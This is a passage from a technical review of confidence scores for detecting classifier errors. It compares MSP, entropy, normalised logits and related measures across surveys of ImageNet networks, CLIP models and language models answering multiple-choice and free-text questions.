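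Subramanyam and colleagues tested DECIDER on classifiers with known weaknesses. One had learned to recognise water birds partly by the water in the background. Another was trained on 19,966 images of dogs but only 5,989 of cats. Other tests used corrupted photographs, or sketches given to a network trained on photographs. They report that DECIDER clearly outperformed its baselines, which included MSP, entropy and energy.

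An advantage over MSP is plausible in these cases. A network that relies on the background can misclassify a land bird beside a lake with high confidence, and its softmax output may show no sign of the error. A second network that uses features such as beaks and feathers might detect it.

The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because the main performance measure, the correlation between flagged predictions and actual errors, depends on one threshold. Subramanyam and colleagues set it so that the share of accepted validation images roughly matched the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier stays overconfident on sketches, that threshold accepts too many of them, and MSP scores badly even if it ranks the errors well. Comparing the measures by AUGRC would separate the effect of a poorly placed threshold from that of poor ranking.

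## Surveys of pretrained image classifiers

FD-Shifts and the medical benchmark used networks trained for those studies, but engineers often download pretrained ones. Public collections contain hundreds of ImageNet classifiers, and two surveys tested how well MSP finds their errors. MSP does this poorly for many of them, including some of the most accurate, but a small change to the logits usually fixes the problem.

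### How well MSP ranks errors in 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured the AUROC of MSP for 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public collections, Torchvision and timm. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. More accurate classifiers did not generally have a higher AUROC. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

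The highest and lowest AUROCs both came from very accurate networks. ViT-L/16-384, a vision transformer with an accuracy of 87.1%, had the highest, and EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with an accuracy of 85.6%, had the lowest. In Cattelan and Silva's risk-coverage curves, the transformer can accept 61.9% of the images at an error rate of 2%. With EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold brings the error rate below about 5%. At low coverage, a stricter threshold raises the error rate because some of the network's most confident predictions are wrong.

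A less accurate network can therefore be the safer choice. ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer, classifies 73.7% of the images correctly, but its accuracy exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. EfficientNet-V2-XL makes little more than half as many errors overall, but it doesn't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. Galil and colleagues also found a vision transformer that could accept 47% of the images with 99% accuracy on those it accepted, while no other kind of network could accept more than 30% at that accuracy.

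Jaeger and colleagues object that AUROC can reward a classifier for making extra errors that are easy to detect. Galil and colleagues answer the same objection from an earlier paper by arguing that the effect appears mainly in artificial examples, and they point to the near-zero correlation with accuracy among their 523 networks. But a correlation near zero over all the networks can hide strong relationships in both directions within families of similar networks:

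| Family | Networks | Correlation of accuracy with AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without extra training | 9 | 1.00 |
| ViT, three best training recipes | 31 | 0.84 |
| XCiT, with distillation | 28 | 0.60 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.68 |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 15 | −0.70 |

Replacing a network with a larger, more accurate one from the same family may therefore improve or worsen the ranking of errors.

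### Training methods behind good and bad rankings

Galil and colleagues isolated the effect of each training method by comparing pairs of networks that had the same architecture and otherwise the same training. Knowledge distillation trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, the teacher. It raised AUROC in almost every pair and had the largest median gain of the methods compared, even when the teacher ranked its own errors badly. Networks pruned to a smaller size and distilled from the original also ranked errors better than the original, but pruning without distillation brought no improvement. It is still not known why distillation helps.

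More training data made little difference. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of photographs, slightly lowered AUROC on the whole. Plex L, a large vision transformer pretrained on four billion images and designed partly to give good uncertainty estimates, reached an AUROC of 0.877. Eighteen transformers pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet-21k scored higher.

The recipe used to train a vision transformer mattered much more. Only three of the seven recipes that Galil and colleagues compared produced the networks with the best rankings. They found no clear explanation, and the only possible cause left on their list was that these three recipes processed more images per training step. They consider advanced image augmentation an unlikely cause because two of the three recipes did not use it.

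That argument rules out augmentation as the cause of the good rankings, but augmentation could still have caused the bad ones. According to the listed settings, all four weaker recipes used CutMix and none of the three successful ones did. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to their areas. The seven recipes also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that CutMix was responsible, but other evidence also links altered training labels to bad rankings.

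Temperature scaling usually improved both calibration and AUROC, which depends on the order of the predictions. AUROC tended to rise for networks with a fitted temperature below 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme, and to fall for those with a fitted temperature above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence.

### Entropy and other scores on 84 classifiers

Cattelan and Silva asked whether a different function of the logits could rank errors better than MSP. They tested 84 ImageNet classifiers, including those Galil and colleagues had highlighted. For each classifier, they used 5,000 labelled images to tune the scores and another 45,000 to test them, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits.

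To compare classifiers of different accuracy, they used their normalised E-AURC, or NAURC:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking) / (error rate − AURC of a perfect ranking)

NAURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. For the six photographs in the first risk-coverage table, MSP has a NAURC of (0.269 − 0.089) / (0.333 − 0.089) = 0.74, and the second score has a NAURC of 0.31.

The table gives the NAURC of six scores on two of the networks. Cattelan and Silva chose EfficientNet-V2-XL because MSP ranked its errors badly, and VGG16 as an example of an older, less accurate network where MSP already worked well. For the second column, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest AURC on the tuning images. For the columns marked "normalised", they rescaled each image's logits before computing the score.

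| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL, untuned | EfficientNet-V2-XL, tuned temperature | EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalised | VGG16, untuned | VGG16, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Gini score | 0.449 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.184 |
| Margin between top two probabilities | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
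| Difference between top two logits | 0.194 | – | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | – | 0.169 | 0.338 | 0.202 |

Untuned entropy did worse than MSP on both networks, and much worse on EfficientNet-V2-XL. The largest logit did worst of all, although on OpenOOD it beat MSP at recognising images very different from the training data. It is a poor substitute for MSP in finding errors on familiar classes.

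Entropy didn't clearly improve on MSP for any of the 84 classifiers. Cattelan and Silva averaged each score's reduction in NAURC relative to MSP, counting any reduction of 0.01 or less as zero. The averages for untuned entropy, the Gini score and the largest logit were all zero. Increases in NAURC also count as zero, so the average doesn't show how much worse entropy was than MSP on a typical network.

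Tuning removed entropy's disadvantage. With a tuned temperature, the average gain over untuned MSP was 0.059 for entropy and 0.058 for MSP, and with normalised logits it was 0.068 for both. The untuned difference between the top two logits gained almost as much, 0.055, without any labelled data, but it made the ranking worse on networks such as VGG16. Entropy's AUROC of 0.68 on EfficientNet-V2-XL with the tuned temperature looks wrong, because other scores with almost the same NAURC had an AUROC of 0.86.

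These figures also help explain why Galil and colleagues got worse results with dropout sampling. They compared the MSP of a single run with the entropy of the average output over 30 dropout runs. AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.850 for a VGG16, and they attribute such losses to dropout. But Cattelan and Silva found that replacing MSP with entropy, without any dropout, lowers the AUROC of what appears to be the same network from 0.866 to 0.856. More than half of the loss may therefore come from entropy.

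### Normalising the logits

The best score on average was the largest logit after normalisation. Cattelan and Silva compute it as follows:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit, so that the new logits average zero.
2. Raise the absolute value of each new logit to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. This number is the p-norm.
3. Divide the largest new logit by the p-norm. The result is the confidence score.
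4. Repeat with whole-number values of p up to 10 on labelled images that the network was not trained on, and keep the value that gives the lowest AURC. If no value clearly beats MSP, use MSP instead.

Suppose a network with 1,000 classes produces two outputs, each with an MSP of 0.50. In the first, the other 999 classes share the remaining probability equally. In the second, one other class has 0.48 and the remaining 998 share 0.02. After step 1, the first output has one large logit, 6.90, and the second has two, 10.10 and 10.06. All the other logits are close to zero. With p = 5, the first output scores 1.00 and the second scores 0.87.

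The score is higher for the first output because no other class has a probability close to that of the predicted class. Like the difference between the top two logits, the score is therefore useful when the network has spread probability over classes that each receive very little of it.

Multiplying all the logits by 2 raises MSP but leaves the normalised score unchanged, because the largest logit and the p-norm both double. Normalisation discards the overall size of the logits. On VGG16 that size evidently contained useful information, since the normalised largest logit had a NAURC of 0.202 and MSP had 0.184. Step 4 would therefore select MSP for that network.

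The method doesn't work with two classes. After step 1 the logits are always h and −h, and dividing h by the p-norm gives 2^(−1/p) whatever the size of h, so every input gets the same score. A hospital that separates normal cells from abnormal ones would have to keep MSP or an equivalent score.

Fewer than 500 labelled images, or less than one for every two classes, were enough to tune the normalised largest logit close to its best result on ImageNet. Its average gain was 0.067 with 500 images and 0.069 with all 5,000. MSP with a tuned temperature needed more data, and its gain fell from 0.058 with 5,000 images to 0.052 with 500. Setting p to 5 for every network gave an average gain of 0.068, so an engineer could skip tuning p and use the labelled images only to decide whether to keep MSP.

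Tuning clearly improved the ranking for 58 of the 84 classifiers. After tuning, an operator using EfficientNet-V2-XL could accept 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%. Tuning also removed most of the differences between classifiers of similar accuracy. For example, RegNet-Y-8GF and ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) both classify 82.8% of the images correctly, but their AURCs with MSP were 0.052 and 0.081. After normalisation, both were 0.041.

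Ranking all 84 classifiers by tuned AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The near-zero correlation that Galil and colleagues found is therefore specific to untuned MSP. An engineer with a few hundred labelled images and many classes can choose the most accurate network and then tune its confidence score.

The gains persisted when Cattelan and Silva tuned the score on ordinary photographs and tested it on corrupted ones. At the second of five levels of corruption, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9%. Rejecting the lowest-scoring images could restore the original accuracy while keeping 52.3% of the images with MSP and 58.6% with the normalised largest logit. The normalised score was also better on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set.

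### Underconfidence and poor rankings

Cattelan and Silva found that networks that gave many images an MSP above 0.999 tended to rank their errors well already. The networks that benefited from tuning had lower MSPs, and those examined in detail were underconfident, meaning that their accuracy was higher than their average MSP. These results contradicted Cattelan and Silva's expectation that normalisation would help overconfident networks. Large logits produce high MSPs, and they had supposed that a network would have learned excessively large logits on some kinds of image and would make more errors on those images.

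Underconfidence can make MSP rank predictions poorly when it comes from probability assigned to very unlikely classes. Cattelan and Silva found this in EfficientNet-B3, another ImageNet network, where the softmax denominator terms for classes ranked 100th and lower added up to about twice the term for the second-ranked class. MSP therefore depended more on hundreds of implausible classes than on the most plausible alternative. The low-ranked classes' total fell to 0.5% of the second class's term with a tuned temperature and to 2.4% with the normalised largest logit.

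Correcting the average confidence does not by itself fix the ranking of predictions. Calibrating EfficientNet-V2-XL by choosing the temperature that gives the highest probability to the correct labels lowered the NAURC of MSP only from 0.440 to 0.351, while the temperature with the best ranking lowered it to 0.196. In Cattelan and Silva's calibration test, choosing the temperature for calibration reduced the calibration error from 0.131 to 0.030, while choosing it for ranking reduced the error only to 0.104. An operator who needs both a good ranking and accurate probabilities could accept or reject inputs using the score that ranks better and fit a separate calibration curve to that score.

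These findings differ from the usual account of neural networks as overconfident, which Guo and colleagues established in 2017 in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In Cattelan and Silva's summary of their explanation, engineers tune networks for accuracy rather than for log loss on new data, so a network can keep getting more accurate while its probabilities become too extreme. Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling to correct the probabilities. However, newer training recipes often discourage extreme probabilities, so some modern networks are underconfident. Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and calibration error over their 523 networks, contrary to what Guo and colleagues had reported for a smaller set.

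In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022), and again in 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported that many methods intended to improve calibration make MSP worse at detecting errors. These methods include mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with labels blended in the same proportion, and label smoothing, which takes a little of the target probability from the labelled class and divides it equally among all the classes.

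### How label smoothing harms the ranking

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested label smoothing separately from other changes to training in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to classify every pixel of the street scenes in Cityscapes. They changed only the amount of smoothing, α, between training runs, and left out mixup and CutMix because those methods also alter the labels.

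Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the operator accepted nearly all the predictions. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than the ordinary ones, and the harm increased with the amount of smoothing. With an error limit of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had close to zero coverage. In one Cityscapes scene, both the ordinary and the smoothed network mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one was highly confident.

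This result is surprising because the smoothed targets preserve the order of the predictions. If the posterior probability of the predicted class is p, a perfectly trained network with K classes would output

(1 − α)p + α/K

This value rises with p, so MSP would rank the predictions in the same order as before. The harm must come from inputs the network has not learned to fit well.

Xia and colleagues trace it to the way training changes the logits. For class k, the derivative of the ordinary training loss with respect to the logit is q_k − y_k, where q_k is the softmax probability and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing adds

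α(y_k − 1/K)

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so the extra term pushes the top logit down by an amount proportional to α(1 − 1/K) when the prediction is right, and up by an amount proportional to α/K when it is wrong. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, these values are 0.0999 and 0.0001. Averaged over the possible labels, the downward push is proportional to α(p − 1/K), so it is strongest for the predictions most likely to be right.

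Correct predictions thus lose more confidence than wrong ones, which narrows the confidence gap between them. This is consistent with the findings on underconfidence, because label smoothing can make a network underconfident on average and still leave it too confident in its errors compared with its correct predictions.

Normalising the logits partly reverses the effect of label smoothing. In a smoothed network, a large top logit may mean that training suppressed it less, which happens when the prediction is less likely to be right. Dividing the logits by their p-norm lowers the confidence of such predictions. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation recovered the performance lost to label smoothing.

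Label smoothing probably explains many of the bad rankings in the two surveys, because Xia and colleagues found that many of the networks with bad rankings had been trained with it. It is so common in ImageNet training that papers often don't mention it. But it can't be the whole explanation if the settings Galil and colleagues list are right, because all three of their successful transformer recipes used it with α = 0.1. The use of CutMix distinguishes the successful recipes from the others better than label smoothing does.

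Distillation also replaces definite labels with spread-out probabilities, yet it improves the ranking, possibly because the teacher's probabilities vary with the image. The teacher can assign nearly all the probability to "cat" for a clear photograph of a cat and divide it between "cat" and "dog" for a blurred one, so the student can learn which images are difficult. Label smoothing spreads the same amount of probability over the classes for every image.

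### Newer classifiers and CLIP

Recent work on error detection often uses CLIP, which can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes. CLIP compares the image's features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. The usual scores therefore apply directly. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) lists MSP, entropy, energy and the largest logit among them.

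CLIP is often well calibrated. The best-calibrated version that Galil and colleagues tested had a calibration error of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the other networks, although it had an extra output layer trained on ImageNet labels. Good calibration on ImageNet doesn't ensure that CLIP's confidence scores can be used to detect its errors on other images. *ViLU* (2025) tested error detection on 13 datasets using maximum concept matching, a version of MSP for models like CLIP. The method's AUROC closely followed CLIP's accuracy. On the satellite images in EuroSAT, CLIP's accuracy was only 35.8% and the AUROC was 64.1%. BayesVLM, an uncertainty method also designed for models like CLIP, reached 74.3%.

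This is a serious weakness because an operator most needs a good confidence score on a dataset where the model makes many errors. It is also consistent with the survey of 523 networks, in which accuracy and AUROC were perfectly correlated among the nine CLIP models. So if a CLIP model has low accuracy on a small labelled sample, MSP may also be poor at separating its errors from its correct predictions.

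*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps MSP but changes the training. It adapts a model with a few labelled images per class, and reduces overconfidence by creating artificial image features and training the model to keep them away from those of the real classes. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) replaces MSP, using CLIP and concepts that people can understand to detect failures. It cites a 2023 finding that MSP is still the best confidence score over many datasets and architectures. Cattelan and Silva's results limit that claim, since tuning produced a clearly better score for more than two-thirds of their classifiers.

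*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) combines MSP with information from a classifier's internal features. Used alone, feature-based scores designed for OOD detection, such as the Mahalanobis distance, are consistently worse than MSP at finding errors. Adding feature information to MSP can still improve AUROC, and the gain was larger for networks whose MSP had a lower AUROC on ordinary ImageNet images. This held for corrupted photographs and for two datasets with more natural shifts, ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) and ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes). The gains were largest on these two datasets.

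This pattern is partly expected, because a bad ranking leaves more room for improvement. Tuning the logits also helps most where MSP ranks errors badly, and it doesn't require the internal features or a second model. Using the features is worth the extra complexity only if they improve on a tuned score.

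## Language models that answer by choosing a label

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the next token after "Answer:" should be a letter, so the model works as a four-class classifier. MSP is then the highest of the four letter probabilities, entropy is computed over all four, and TCP is the probability of the correct letter.

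### Probability on tokens other than the letters

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Token | Whole vocabulary | Letters only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.050 |
| All others | 0.20 | – |

The model's answer is B. Its MSP is 0.60 over the whole vocabulary, or 0.75 after dividing the letter probabilities by their sum. The entropy over the four letters is 0.82 nats, out of a maximum of 1.39. A second question with all its probability on the letters and 0.65 on the top one would rank above the first by whole-vocabulary MSP (0.65 against 0.60) but below it by letters-only MSP (0.65 against 0.75).

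Entropy over the whole vocabulary depends on how the other 0.20 of the probability is spread. It is 1.16 nats if a single token such as "The" has all of it, and 2.54 nats if 1,000 tokens share it equally. The MSP is 0.60 in both cases. The extra entropy may reflect only uncertainty about phrasing, such as whether to write "B" or "The answer is B".

Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested letters-only and whole-vocabulary entropy on MMLU with ten small models. For every model, answers were further from the correct ones when letters-only entropy was high. Whole-vocabulary entropy had the opposite relationship for one model, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

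With four options, MSP and letters-only entropy can differ only slightly in how they rank answers by uncertainty. An answer with an MSP above about 0.81 always has lower entropy than one with an MSP of 0.5 or less. With 1,000 classes, even an MSP of 0.90 doesn't guarantee lower entropy.

### MSP in 14 chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether MSP is lower for wrong answers. They gave 14 chat models questions from five datasets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out whom a pronoun refers to). They phrased the instructions in two ways, which made nearly 600,000 prompts. For each response, they recorded the MSP over the whole vocabulary at the token that gave the answer.

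Results for eight of the models, in percent and averaged over the datasets and phrasings, were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 69.4 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 71.2 | 68.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
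| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 | – |

MSP did better than the largest logit for ten of the twelve models on which the two could be compared. It also usually does better for image classifiers on familiar classes.

A model's accuracy is only a rough guide to how useful its MSP will be. More accurate models generally ranked their errors better, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and AUROC. But SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, and their AUROCs differed by nearly 16 points. The larger of two Yi models was 17 points more accurate than the smaller, yet its AUROC was only 0.7 points higher. The two Gemma 3 models that Rabanser and Papernot tested also differed in accuracy but not in how well they ranked errors relative to chance.

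The average AUROC also varied by dataset. It was 57.9 on WinoGrande and between 66.6 and 71.9 on the other four, although WinoGrande's questions were not unusually hard.

Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. Miscalibration affects where an operator should set the threshold for answering. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and an abstention scores 0. By Chow's reasoning, a calibrated model should answer when its MSP is above 2/3. Plaut and colleagues instead chose each model's threshold using 20 labelled questions. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score per 100 questions from 1.7 to 27.0 points and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

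### MSP, margin and entropy on the same questions

Direct tests of MSP against entropy on multiple-choice questions are rare. A close substitute is the comparison with the margin in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026). The AUROCs for two models were:

| Model and language | MSP | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.736 | 0.734 |
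| Qwen, Arabic | 0.648 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.595 | 0.579 |

MSP was slightly better every time, but the choice of model and language made a much larger difference.

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, recorded MSP and entropy for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. For right and wrong answers respectively, MSP averaged 0.554 and 0.249, and entropy averaged 0.84 and 1.57 nats. When either measure indicated too much uncertainty, Sun gave the model its previous answer and told it to solve the question afresh. The second attempt raised accuracy on these questions from 42.6% to 80.8%. The model had answered 89.1% of the other questions correctly.

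These results can't show which measure is better, because the recorded probabilities seem to be even splits between options. For correct answers, the average entropy equals the average of −log MSP to six decimal places. Entropy is never lower than −log MSP, and the two are equal only if all options with nonzero probability are equally likely. An even split over k options has an MSP of 1/k and an entropy of log k, so both measures rank such outputs identically. Even splits would also explain why 16 pairs of thresholds produced only three different rates of repeated questions. Real softmax outputs are almost never exactly even, so the probabilities were probably extracted incorrectly.

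Moore and colleagues asked the models about 3,000 opinion-survey questions and checked whether each measure of the models' uncertainty matched the disagreement among human respondents. Letters-only and whole-vocabulary entropy both had correlations of at least 0.5 with human disagreement for every model, while the correlation for the top token's probability was not consistently significant. This comparison may favour entropy, because human disagreement was itself measured as the entropy of the responses. It also provides little evidence about detecting errors, because most opinion questions have no right answer.

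How well entropy predicts errors varies by subject. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025), entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 in biology but only 0.55 in mathematics. It worked better for questions that depend on knowledge than for those that depend on reasoning.

A model's internal computations can add information to MSP. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, trained a simple error detector for nine instruction-tuned models on five datasets. Each layer of a model adds a vector to a running total, from which the model computes its answer. The detector combines MSP with measurements of these vectors, such as whether a layer's vector points away from the final total. It had a lower AURC than MSP alone in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset.

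The improvement was largest where MSP did badly. For Llama 3.3 70B, AURC (multiplied by 100) fell from 30.3 to 10.1 on questions about choosing a summary, but only from 1.8 to 1.4 on reading comprehension. The detector needed about 8,000 labelled questions per dataset, whereas Plaut and colleagues used 20 to set a threshold.

### Instruction tuning

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions that listed lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

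Chat models are trained further to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards preferred responses, which can concentrate probability on a few of them even when the correct answer is uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models were poorly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Adjusting the temperature could also change the ranking by MSP, as it can with image classifiers.

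Plaut and colleagues also attribute their chat models' overconfidence to fine-tuning. Their evidence is indirect because they compared the chat models with the pretrained models that Kadavath and colleagues studied, not with the same chat models before fine-tuning.

### Reasoning before the answer

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models to answer MMLU questions either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy, but it also raised the probability of the chosen letter, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The calibration errors for five of the models were:

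| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, after reasoning | Same answer both times, direct | Same answer both times, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

In the last two columns, accuracy is the same with and without reasoning because the answers are the same. The calibration error still rose for all seven models, so changes in the answers can't explain the overconfidence.

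A likely reason is that the letter probabilities depend on the reasoning already written. Suppose a model's reasoning supports B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, and the model then gives the supported letter a probability of 0.99. Every response has an MSP of 0.99 and an entropy over the letters close to zero, even though the model chooses B only about 60% of the time. Sampling several responses and counting the answers would reveal this uncertainty, which neither measure reflects.

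Fu and colleagues measured calibration, not ranking, so their results don't show how much harder it becomes to find the errors.

### Learning true-class probability

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to output a score, called P(IK) for "I know", that predicts whether the model can answer a question. For each training question, they sampled 30 free-text answers at temperature 1 and marked each as right or wrong. The expected share of right answers equals the total probability the model gives to correct answers, which is the free-text equivalent of TCP. P(IK) is therefore a learned estimate of TCP, as is ConfidNet's score.

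They tested whether P(IK) could identify the questions for which more than half the sampled answers were right. The AUROCs for the 52-billion-parameter model were:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

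Training on more kinds of question helped even on the mathematics problems, which were in neither training set. However, an estimate learned from one task can be unreliable on another.

In another of their methods, the model proposes a free-text answer and then chooses a label for it, (A) true or (B) false. The confidence score is the probability of "true", not the MSP. If "true" has a probability of 0.1, the MSP is 0.9, although the proposed answer is probably wrong.

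### The most likely answer and entropy in free text

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68. The counterpart of MSP is the probability of the most likely whole answer, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls maximum sequence probability and also abbreviates to MSP. The counterpart of entropy is the probability-weighted average of −log p over all possible answers, which researchers estimate by sampling answers from the model.

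In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024), Aichberger and colleagues argue for measuring uncertainty by the probability of the most likely answer. As in classification, a loss that counts errors leads to a measure based on the highest probability, while the logarithmic loss leads to entropy. The highest probability also takes less compute to approximate than entropy, because the model can generate one answer by choosing the most probable token at each step. The score, called G-NLL, is that answer's negative log-probability. This procedure can miss the most likely answer, because an answer that starts with a less probable token may be more probable overall.

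Under this argument, every other wording counts as an error, but a user usually cares about the meaning. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and assigns probability 0.35 to "Canberra", 0.25 to "It is Canberra", 0.20 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.20 to "Sydney". For a second question, it assigns probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 to two answers with different meanings.

| Score | Australia | Second question | Ranked safer |
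|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely wording | 0.35 | 0.55 | second question |
| Entropy over wordings | 1.36 | 0.69 | second question |
| Probability of the most likely meaning | 0.80 | 0.55 | Australia |
| Entropy over meanings | 0.50 | 0.69 | Australia |

If the probabilities are accurate, the chance of error is 20% for Australia and 45% for the second question. Grouping the wordings by meaning corrects both measures, and under the loss that counts errors, the measure to use is then the probability of the most likely meaning. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because each class has one output, and lettered options avoid it because Canberra would be a single letter. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported an early sign of the problem when it found that calibration improved if each candidate answer was phrased in several ways.

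Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. To compute it, one samples several answers and groups those that mean the same. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares it with the negative log-probability of the answer. The E-AURCs for Llama 3.2 3B were:

| Questions | Negative log-probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.194 | 0.045 |
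| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.244 | 0.163 |
| MedicalQA | 0.225 | 0.210 |

Semantic entropy was better on all three, though only slightly on the last. But it differs from the other score both in using entropy and in grouping the answers by meaning. Comparing it with the probability of the most likely meaning would isolate the effect of entropy.

Tests without grouping have given smaller and less consistent differences. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.618 for the answer's probability and 0.581 for the average entropy of its tokens, using Llama 3.2 1B on one dataset. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares token entropy with the tokens' negative log-probability in 12 models that accept images. Every version of either measure computed from a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.65 or 0.66. With an additional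 answer sampled at temperature 1, the average was 0.74 for entropy and 0.71 to 0.73 for negative log-probability.

Entropy did better on mathematics problems in *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), which estimates the entropy of whole answers by generating several candidates in parallel. The method uses Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

(1 / (1 − α)) log Σ p_i^α

Rényi entropy becomes ordinary entropy as α approaches 1, equals −log of the Gini score at α = 2, and approaches −log MSP as α grows. At α = 1, it had a higher AUROC than the answer's log-probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 0.004 to 0.051. Six of these gains were statistically significant.

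Answer length complicates such comparisons. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.37 and a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.13. Length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85 on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, but only 0.48 to 0.63 on the school problems in GSM8K. A score that depends on length can therefore do well on one dataset because length predicts correctness there, which may not be true of another dataset.

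### Access to the probabilities

Anyone running an open model can read all its logits, but a company's interface may return only some of the probabilities, or none. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues could get probabilities but not logits from OpenAI's interface, so they couldn't test the largest logit as an uncertainty measure for OpenAI's models. In 2026, Sun obtained log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens from DeepSeek's interface. These are enough to compute the MSP over the whole vocabulary, but not the exact entropy. Scores computed over only the option letters are also inexact if any of those letters is not among the 20 tokens.

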